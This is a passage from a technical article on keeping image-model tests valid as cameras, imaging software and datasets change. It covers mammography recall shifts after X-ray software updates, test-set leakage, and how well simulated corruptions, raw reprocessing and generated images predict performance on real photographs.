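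The new photographs may also differ from the old ones in more than ISO, because a lamp may have aged or someone may have moved the table or thrown away the mugs. The tester should repeat a few of the old settings in the same session. If the model does clearly better or worse on the repeats than on the originals, something else has changed, and the ISO 8000 results shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as the old ones.

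Lock-in is a particular problem for programs that choose the exposure, such as Lens and MVP. Researchers have mostly tested them on stored photographs at 27 settings. A camera with third-stop steps has 19 ISO values, 25 exposure times and 11 apertures over the same ranges. That makes 5,225 combinations, of which the stored photographs cover about 0.5%. If a program would have chosen 1/250 s, the nearest stored photographs are at 1/60 and 1/1000 s. Photographing all 5,225 combinations for 1,000 prints under six lighting conditions would take over 31 million photographs, and Im and colleagues call it infeasible to capture every configuration.

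Stored photographs also can't show how fast such a program would run on a real camera. Im and colleagues give 2.41 seconds as the time to capture all 27 settings. That equals the sum of the exposure times (nine each at 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 s), so it apparently leaves out the time the camera needs to change settings and save files. The stored photographs also don't show any movement of the object between the first shot and the last.

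### Updates, new devices and old telephones

A fixed model gets the same score on a fixed set of images every year, even if the cameras in use change, so no one can tell from the score that the test has gone out of date.

The clearest case is from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial program on past mammograms from five X-ray units of the same make and model. On four of the units, the share of women the program would have recalled for further tests jumped when the X-ray machine's software was updated from version 1.7 to 1.8. The program itself hadn't changed. Its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, while the first human reader's recall rate stayed roughly the same. The four units were updated at different times, so a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the jumps.

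A test set from version 1.7 would not have revealed this problem. The remedy was to set a separate threshold for each version. With those thresholds, the program would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 277 of the 303 cancers that routine screening had detected.

A newer case has more causes mixed together. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography program at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, without using its results in patient care. They had set its thresholds on images from around 2016. The program recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers chose new thresholds, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They wanted each rate to be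 at most two percentage points above the human readers' rate, which by then was 4.7% at both services. The second service still exceeded that limit by more than three points.

The program still ranked cancers above healthy cases, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer X-ray machines, changes in how the human readers worked, and a different mix of cases. Their older data support the first explanation. The program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one, though the two groups of women also differed.

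Manufacturers update imaging software frequently, and the effect on breast cancer models was unclear, so Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied it at several centres in *The impact of updated imaging software*.

Objects in a test set also become dated, like the flip phones in ImageNet. Sites change when new staff arrive, or when someone repaints a wall or moves a camera. Even small changes can make a model less accurate. *FathomNet* describes a detector trained on images from Monterey Bay that did reasonably well there, but on another institution's images from a chain of Pacific seamounts, it missed many animals and reported many that weren't there. The reasons included slightly different camera angles, unfamiliar species and denser coral.

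Even the images can disappear if a test set is only a list of web addresses, so it should contain the files themselves.

### Wear from reuse

Developers keep the models that do well on a popular test, so its scores may creep up faster than performance on new images. The early evidence suggests that this effect is small. On ImageNetV2, the better models kept their lead. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked at more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could check their scores on one part of the test data again and again, but the final ranking came from a part that they never got scores for. The two sets of scores showed little evidence of substantial over-tuning. (Some later papers, including *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), cite the drop on ImageNetV2 as a sign of over-tuning, but that isn't what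 Recht and colleagues concluded.)

This is less reassuring for camera tests, because in both studies the fresh images usually came from much the same sources as the old ones. Developers who spend years choosing models that do well on SNAP may end up with models that suit its one Canon camera. Those models would also score well on fresh photographs from the same Canon, so only testing with a second camera would reveal the problem.

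A test set also goes out of date when its images get into training data, and the recent evidence on this is worse. Suppose a model is right on 70% of new photographs and on all photographs it has memorised. If it has memorised a tenth of the test set, it scores 73% and beats a model that scores 72% without having seen any of the test images.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) looked for images that occur in both the training and test parts of the same dataset, and found some in every dataset it examined. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of pathology models with four benchmarks drawn from a large public cancer archive. It found heavy overlap, both in patients' cases and in the institutions that supplied the tissue, and linked the overlap to inflated scores for several published models. The overlap in institutions was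 always larger, even where removing shared cases seemed to have worked. For a camera test, this matters as much as shared cases, because a slide that is new to the model can still come from a hospital whose scanner and stain were in the training data.

Removing leaked test images afterwards is difficult because nobody can be sure which images are copies. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a public collection of training images, compared every image in the collection with the test sets of 66 benchmarks and flagged those above a certain similarity. It studied the effect of removing the flagged images but left them in the published collection, because similarity doesn't prove that an image has leaked. The comparison software and data are also public, so developers can remove the flagged images themselves.

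Recapture doesn't solve this. A model that has seen an ImageNet picture with its label may still recognise a photograph of a printed copy, and a search for identical files won't find the overlap because the photograph is a new file. Testers can still use the recaptured set to compare exposures, since the same pictures appear at every setting, though the model may be more robust on pictures it has memorised than on unfamiliar ones.

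Leaks can also hide the failures that camera tests look for. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, which examines public brain-tumour scans, points out that a model that has memorised a scan doesn't need a shortcut, so a test on memorised scans will never reveal a shortcut the model has learned. In the apple example, a model that remembers individual apples would pass even if it judged every unfamiliar apple by the yellow cast.

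### Reasons to keep a set fixed

Replacing the test set every year to avoid these problems means that results from different years can't be compared directly. Suppose version 1 of a model scores 80% on the 2025 set and version 2 scores 84% on the 2026 set. If version 1 scores 86% when run on the 2026 set, the new photographs are easier and the model has got worse, even though its yearly score rose.

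A fixed test set keeps changes in the images from being mistaken for changes in the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammography software on the same 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. The women and the X-ray machines were the same for both versions, so any difference in the risk scores must come from the software. But the examinations date from 2009 to 2018, so the comparison can't show how either version handles machines that Norwegian hospitals have bought since.

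### Keeping a test useful

The main remedies solve different problems, and a tester can combine them:

| Remedy | Helps against | Doesn't help against | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test server | Test images in training data, unlimited attempts | Ageing | Someone has to run it for years |
| Fixed core with yearly additions | Ageing, while old results stay comparable | Leaks, if the files are public | A few cameras a year |
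| Stored raw files | Some changes in processing | New lenses and sensors, changed objects | Storage |
| Small local checks | Updates, new sites, badly set thresholds | Rare errors | Staff time at every site |

With a hidden test server, the organiser keeps the images and labels, runs the developers' programs and returns only the scores. Developers could still tune on the scores if they could submit without limit, so the organiser should limit the number of attempts and reserve some of the images for a final score, as Kaggle does. A hidden server doesn't work well for models that run only on their owner's computers, because the organiser has to send the images there and can't verify that the owner deletes them.

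**A fixed core with yearly additions.** For the apple model, the core could be 14 phones, with three new ones drawn every year from the phone models that customers have bought since. At €480 per phone, the additions cost €1,440 a year. The tester should report the core and the additions separately, because an average over both would change whenever the mix does. The tester should also keep old versions of the apple model and run them on each year's new photographs. Without those results, the tester can't tell whether a lower score comes from a harder set of phones or a worse model. If the files are public, the core will probably leak eventually, so the tester should keep at least the newest photographs private.

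Raw files take up more space than JPEGs, but storing them is usually cheaper than photographing a hundred scenes again whenever the processing changes. Adding a phone with a new sensor to the test set still requires new photographs.

**Small local checks** are the only remedy of the four that would have caught the Scottish update soon after it happened. The simplest check needs no labels, only a count of how often the program raises an alarm. If it normally recalls 6% of women, 500 examinations should give about 30 recalls, and usually between 20 and 40. Sixty would be a clear warning. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week, so the site should also look at the human readers' recall rate for the same weeks. If both have risen, the patients may have changed rather than the machine.

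But a count doesn't show whether the program still finds the cancers, and checking that takes many examinations. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate in their own data, about eight such cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. In Scotland, the program's manufacturer needed 16,204 examinations, including 200 confirmed cancers, to set a threshold for the site, and then 35 more cancers to adjust it for the new software version. Few hospitals can collect that much data for every update.

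Paired capture makes a local check much cheaper when the subject can be stored without changing. A pathology laboratory, for example, can keep 50 slides and rescan them after each update. If the model flagged 20 of them before the update and flags 31 afterward, the laboratory knows the same afternoon that the update matters. It can then go back to the old version, if the manufacturer allows it, until someone has set a new threshold.

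## When simulated images can stand in for captured ones

A laboratory can rescan its 50 slides only on a scanner that it has access to. To find out how a model would do on other devices, or at settings nobody has photographed, a tester can simulate the images instead. There are four main ways to do it:

| Method | What the tester can vary | Where it departs from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting finished images | Noise, blur, brightness, contrast, compression, artificial weather | The change comes after the camera's processing |
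| Reprocessing raw data | Every step of the ISP | The lens, sensor and lighting stay those of the original photograph |
| Rendering 3D scenes | Objects, viewpoint and light, and with a camera model also lens, sensor and ISP | Shapes, materials and light are approximations |
| Generating images with AI | Anything the generator has learned to depict | Nothing in the process calculates how light reaches a sensor |

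### What each method can vary

Software corruptions are the easiest option because they need only finished images. ImageNet-C is the standard example. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, list 15 common corruptions of this type, each at five strengths: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Some imitate how an effect looks but not what causes it. The frost corruption, for instance, overlays a partly transparent picture of frost on the photograph.

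Reprocessing raw data keeps the sensor's readings but changes the processing that turns them into an image. If the tester knows exactly what processing the new image signal processor (ISP) applies, the result is the image the original sensor would have produced with that ISP.

Raw data also let the tester simulate a shorter exposure, provided they add noise. Suppose a pixel collected 10,000 photons, so that its shot noise is about 100. Halving the value gives 5,000 with noise of 50, but a real exposure of half the length would have noise of about 71, the square root of 5,000. To match it, the tester must add random noise of 50 before running the ISP (50² + 50² ≈ 71²). The tester can't simulate a longer exposure, because doubling a value also doubles its noise. Doubling 5,000 ± 71 gives 10,000 ± 141, while a real exposure would have given 10,000 ± 100.

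Rendering starts from 3D models and calculates how light bounces off them. A full camera model would then blur that light as the lens does, pass it through the sensor's colour filters, draw a random photon count for each pixel, and run an ISP on the result. The tester could swap any of these parts separately, which no test on captured images allows.

Simulated tests of vision models often don't simulate the camera itself. Leinberger's (2026) master's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, used the game engine Unreal Engine 5 to vary viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog, but not the lens or sensor. Among the lighting conditions, dim light consistently gave the best accuracy, which isn't very surprising because the alternatives were red, blue, green and yellow light. But a real camera in dim light has to raise its gain or lengthen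 its exposure, and the test doesn't include the resulting noise or motion blur.

Generative models need neither raw files nor 3D models. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, started from Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures. For each class and each type of change, they trained a small set of extra weights that push the picture towards, say, "a mug in heavy snow". If θ are the generator's own weights and Δ the extra ones, the generator runs with

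$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\Delta,$$

and the tester raises *s* to get more snow. The extra weights are switched off during the first quarter of the generation steps, which keeps the object's shape roughly the same.

Dünkel and colleagues generated 192,168 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 changes: eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo, and six kinds of bad weather or air. None of the 14 is a camera setting. Someone could train the extra weights on "photographed at ISO 12800", but the generator has learned only which pictures tend to go with such words. High-ISO photographs probably show concerts and night streets more often than breakfast tables, so the scene might change along with the noise. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the training data leave confounds of this kind.

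Generated pictures also differ from photographs before the tester changes anything. A ResNet-50 recognised 68% of the pictures generated from an ordinary text prompt, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues adapted the generator to match ImageNet's pictures of each class. Without that step, a tester could have wrongly attributed the six-point difference to the weather instead of the generator.

The generator also sometimes loses the object altogether, so Dünkel and colleagues discarded any picture that failed at least two of four automatic checks. On pictures they had labelled by hand, this removed 88% of the failures and 12% of the good pictures. A filter that mostly removes hard pictures makes every model look more robust than it is. An older filter removed 36% of the good pictures, and a ResNet-50's accuracy then seemed to fall less than it really did.

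### Twelve pipelines from the same raw data

Oala and colleagues compared raw reprocessing with software corruptions on two tasks. One was to classify white blood cells in 940 microscope images, which a specialist had sorted into nine classes. The other was to mark the cars in 548 small tiles cut from 12 drone photographs taken from a height of 250 m.

Their software ISP has seven steps. They kept black level, white balance, colour correction and the final brightness curve the same throughout. For the remaining steps, they used three methods of demosaicing, two of sharpening and two of denoising, which gives 12 pipelines. They trained a model on the images from each pipeline and tested it on the images from all twelve. The scores are averages over five rounds with different images held out.

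The corruption test used images from each model's training pipeline, altered in ten ways at medium strength. It left out corruptions such as fog and snow, which have no counterpart in an image signal processor.

| Test images | Cells (accuracy) | Cars (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pipeline as in training | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Other pipelines | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Software corruptions | 0.55 | 0.49 |

(Overlap is the area that the model and the human annotator both marked as car, divided by the area that at least one of them marked. The paper's appendix also lists the scores by training pipeline, and these average about 0.61 and 0.54 under corruptions. They seem to include the uncorrupted images, but that accounts for only part of the difference.)

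On cells, the average loss was small because the models did well on most of the pipelines, but they did much worse on images from one of them. On cars, the losses were more spread out, and for some pairs of pipelines, models trained on either one did poorly on the other. Changing only the demosaicing method lowered one model's overlap from 0.70 with the method it had trained on to 0.67 and 0.66 with the other two.

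Oala and colleagues then ranked the twelve training pipelines by average score, once on the reprocessed images and once on the corrupted ones, to see which a developer would choose. The top three pipelines in each ranking had none in common for cells and one in common for cars. They conclude that physically unfaithful tests can lead a developer to select the wrong model.

### How much the comparison proves

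The loss under corruptions was more than 13 times as large as the loss between pipelines for cells, and about four times as large for cars. These ratios are little evidence about realism, because "medium" is a point on the corruption software's own scale, which nobody has calibrated to the differences between cameras. A weaker corruption would also have produced a loss of 0.02, and an ISP with sufficiently odd settings could produce a loss of 0.27. A fairer comparison would first choose the strength at which both tests produce the same average loss, then compare which models and images fail.

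The changed ranking is a better argument, because it doesn't depend on how hard the tests are overall. Based on the published rankings, the rank correlation between the corruption test and the pipeline test (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) is about 0.12 for cells and 0.24 for cars. It should be much closer to 1 if the corruption test were just a harsher version of the pipeline test.

But for cells, the twelve training pipelines are nearly tied, with average accuracies on the reprocessed images ranging from 79% to 83%. With 940 images, an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so twelve equally good models with independent errors would also span about four points. These models share their test images, which reduces the scatter, but randomness in training adds some back. Another sign of noise is that the model trained on matching images came first for only three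 of the twelve test pipelines, although one would expect it to have an advantage.

If both rankings were random, their top threes would share no models 38% of the time. The lack of overlap could therefore mean either that the tests measure different things or that they are too small to rank these models.

The results for cars are less convincing than they first look, because the three leaders on corrupted images came second, eighth and eleventh on reprocessed ones. They look more convincing at first partly because the scores are further apart, ranging from 0.61 to 0.68 on reprocessed images and from 0.46 to 0.60 on corrupted ones. The three leaders on corrupted images also all combine the same sharpening filter with the same type of denoising, which is unlikely to be luck.

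However, the same three models also led on the uncorrupted images, and the rankings with and without corruptions are similar (a rank correlation of about 0.80). In the corruption test, each model started from images processed like its own training images, whereas in the pipeline test all models were tested on the same twelve sets. Some models may therefore have had easier images in the corruption test, in which case the change in ranking comes partly from the design. All 548 tiles also come from just 12 photographs, so the ranking might differ with other car parks.

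All of the cell images in the experiment came from one microscope, and all of the drone images came from one drone. The twelve pipelines are textbook methods from public software packages, not copies of the ISPs in particular products. Oala and colleagues describe how an engineer could imitate the microscopes of two laboratories, but in their main results they don't compare such predictions with images from another real device. So the experiment doesn't show which of the two tests comes closer to the effect of a new microscope.

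There is still good reason to prefer raw reprocessing when only the ISP will change, for example before a firmware update whose settings the manufacturer has published, because it alters the same processing stage as the update. A new device can also differ in ways that reprocessing misses. Oala and colleagues list such gaps in their own method, including the colour filters and optical blur on the microscope, and the choice of lens, f-number and ISO on the drone.

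### Searching for settings that break the model

Oala and colleagues used a gradient search to show that the cell model is sensitive to black level. Testing on the twelve pipelines could not have shown this, because they all used the same black level.

The search covers a much wider range of settings than the twelve pipelines. In its full mathematical form, the adjustable ISP has 78 parameters: 4 for black level, 27 for demosaicing, 3 for white balance, 9 for colour correction, 9 for sharpening, 25 for denoising and 1 for the brightness curve. Trying just two values of each would require 2<sup>78</sup> pipelines. The search instead uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how to change all the parameters to lower the objective and takes a small step in that direction.

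The search minimises λ times the change in the images minus the model's error, so what it finds depends on λ. Suppose setting A changes the images by 0.02 and causes an error of 0.5, while setting B changes them by 0.10 and causes an error of 0.9:

| | Setting A | Setting B | The search prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 10 × 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.30 | 10 × 0.10 − 0.9 = +0.10 | A |
| λ = 1 | 1 × 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.48 | 1 × 0.10 − 0.9 = −0.80 | B |

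A tester should therefore run the search at several values of λ, as Oala and colleagues did. With a large λ, the search finds harmful settings that hardly change the picture, and a person looking at the images would probably miss them.

The tester then needs to check whether any real camera uses settings close to the harmful ones. If no camera on the tester's list has a black level near a harmful one, for example, the developer only needs to note the limit in the instructions.

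The settings also shouldn't be used to compare models, because they are the worst ones for the model used in the search, and other models would look better on them than they deserve. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect for ImageNet-A, whose makers selected images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among stronger models, each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

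### Whether robustness carries over

Developers test models on corrupted images and also train them on altered images to make them more robust. They then report better scores on ImageNet-C, but researchers disagree about how much this training helps with real photographs.

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They argue that raw scores are misleading, because a model that is better on ordinary images is usually better on unusual ones too. They therefore fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones, and defined a model's effective robustness as the amount by which it beats the prediction:

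$$\rho = \text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose standard models that score 90% on the old images typically score 82% on the new ones, and those that score 80% typically score 70%. A model that scores 90% and 82% then has an effective robustness of zero, while one that scores 80% and 74% has an effective robustness of four points, even though it is less accurate on the new images.

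Among models with some special training, effective robustness to corruptions hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the second test set of Flickr photographs (correlation 0.24). Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several sets of unaltered photographs, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with cases in which robustness did carry over. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 63.9% of them wrong. Combining two methods of altering the training images cut the error to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%, so the model hadn't just become better at everything. Taori and colleagues also looked at this case and agree, putting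 the combination 11.2 points above their curve.

Hendrycks and colleagues also searched Flickr for "blurry" pictures and kept 1,000 of them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Blurry photographs are closer to the effect of a camera fault than a picture of an embroidered goldfish is, but a photograph that someone has labelled "blurry" is probably blurrier than most photographs from a slightly worse lens.

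The two groups mostly measured different things. Much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 came from how its makers selected the images. They did not set out to make the images noisier or blurrier, so there is little reason to expect training on noise to help. Training on distorted textures plausibly helps with paintings and blur, because both change textures. We can't infer much from either result about images from a new sensor.

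Hendrycks and colleagues included one test with a change of camera. They trained classifiers on 200,000 Google Street View pictures of shopfronts from North America, all taken in 2019 with a newer camera system, and tested them on 10,000 pictures from an older system, with the year and region held constant. The different ways of altering the training images performed about equally well, but the test can't show whether any of them would reduce a drop in accuracy caused by a different camera, because changing the camera barely lowered accuracy. The researchers also found no consistent visible difference between the two sets of pictures. By contrast, error rates roughly doubled on French shopfronts.

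The fine-tuning experiment by Baek and colleagues is more informative about cameras. Fine-tuning on images altered in software helped on ImageNet-C but not on captured photographs, though the experiment covered only one model and one camera.

### Newer evidence, from 2025 and 2026

Agnihotri and colleagues take the side of the corruptions. They tested models that divide street scenes into road, cars, people and so on. All of the models had learned from Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary street scenes. The researchers compared each model's scores on corrupted Cityscapes images with its scores on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog:

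| Real photographs | Corruption | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | Average of all 15 | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Frost | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Night | Brightness | 0.27 |

The paper concludes that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones on average, but not individually. The table also shows that a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it predicts, since artificial frost predicted the effect of real fog better than artificial fog did. The weakest match is brightness, the corruption closest to photography, probably because changing brightness in software adds none of the noise and motion blur of a night photograph.

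But Agnihotri and colleagues used raw scores, to which Taori and colleagues' objection applies. Three models might score 60, 70 and 80 on ordinary street scenes, and each lose 10 points to corruptions and 25 in real bad weather. The corrupted scores (50, 60, 70) would then correlate perfectly with the bad-weather scores (35, 45, 55), but the ordinary scores would predict them just as well, so the corruption test would add no information. Some of the 0.76 may arise this way. Comparing effective robustness on the corrupted and real bad-weather images would show how much.

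The same caution applies to rendered images. Leinberger reports that the rankings of 28 model configurations on rendered images correlate strongly with their rankings on established tests of unusual images, and less strongly with their rankings on images close to ImageNet. This is encouraging for ranking models, but not for estimating their absolute accuracy on photographs, which was substantially higher than on rendered images.

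Dünkel and colleagues checked their generated weather against real photographs in OOD-CV, a dataset with labels for the type of weather. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV was right on about 95% of the generated pictures until the strength *s* reached 1.5, and its accuracy fell from 2.0 onwards. Even so, its accuracy was higher over the whole range, up to 3.0, than on the real bad-weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. Generated weather may also be easier for the model than real weather, but this is hard to tell without paired photographs in good and bad weather.

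Their results also show why testing at one strength isn't enough. When they turned photographs into paintings, a plain vision transformer did better than the other types of network at low strength and worse at high strength, so a test at a single strength could have ranked it above or below the others, depending on the strength chosen.

None of these three newer studies changed the camera, so anyone using simulated images in a camera test still has to check them against captured ones.

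### Calibrating a simulator on a small captured set

*Which* changes the tester simulates makes a large difference. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness on real images much better than others, and proposes a method for choosing them. For a camera, a small set of paired photographs can guide the choice:

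1. **Capture pairs.** The tester photographs perhaps 400 subjects with the old camera, saving the raw data, and with the new one. The settings should include both ends of the range that the simulator will later have to fill.
2. **Adjust the simulator on half of the subjects.** The aim is that the model gets the same subjects right and wrong on simulated as on captured images. Matching the pixels as closely as possible isn't enough.
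3. **Check it on the other half,** with several models that had no part in step 2.
4. **Predict a setting that was held back.** If the tester has photographs at ISO 2000, 4000 and 16000, the simulator should predict the scores at 4000 from the other two before anyone trusts it at 8000.
5. **Fill gaps, but don't extend the range.** Beyond the highest captured ISO, the camera may process its images in a way that the simulator has never had to match.
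6. **Photograph whatever decides the verdict.** If a simulated setting would make the model fail, a few dozen real photographs at that setting can confirm it or clear the model.

For step 3, suppose five models get these scores, in percent:

| Model | Old camera | New camera, captured | Reprocessed raw data | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| 2 | 88 | 82 | 85 | 62 |
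| 3 | 86 | 74 | 78 | 66 |
| 4 | 84 | 79 | 82 | 58 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 73 | 60 |

The models score three or four points too high on the reprocessed images, but their ranking is the same as on the captured images. With five models, an exact match would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The corrupted images are too hard, which would be acceptable if the ranking were right. But its rank correlation with the captured images is only 0.3, and model 4 comes last when it should be third. The ranking is closer to the one on the old camera, so the tester learns little from the corrupted images about the change of camera.

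Checking whether simulated images rank the models in the same order as real photographs is useful only if the models differ by more than chance. With 200 photographs, models 1 and 4 could easily swap places in a second round of real photographs, so if the simulated images reverse their order, that isn't evidence against the simulator.

If the order is right, the tester can use the captured pairs to correct the level as well:

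$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{simulated}_{\text{many}} + (\text{captured} - \text{simulated})_{\text{pairs}}.$$

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the captured images and 86% of the simulated ones in the 200 pairs from step 3, and also on 86% of 5,000 further simulated images. The estimated accuracy on captured images is 86 + (80 − 86) = 80%. Its precision depends on how often the model's results differ between the two versions of a subject. If they differ for 10% of subjects (8% right only in the simulation, 2% right only in the capture), the 95% margin is about 4.4 points, compared with 5.5 for the 200 captured photographs alone. Adding the 5,000 simulated images therefore improves precision about as much as adding 116 captured photographs would. With a better simulator, where results differ for only 2% of subjects and accuracy is one point higher on simulated images than on captured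 ones, the margin would be about 2.2 points, and the simulated images would be equivalent to about 1,000 extra photographs.

At a setting between the captured ones, the estimate also assumes that the correction is the same as at the neighbouring settings, which is why step 4 matters. The correction applies to only one camera, so the tester has to repeat the calibration for every new phone, and after any firmware update that changes the processing. For a claim about phones in general, the sample size is the number of phones, and simulating more photographs from the same phones doesn't increase it.
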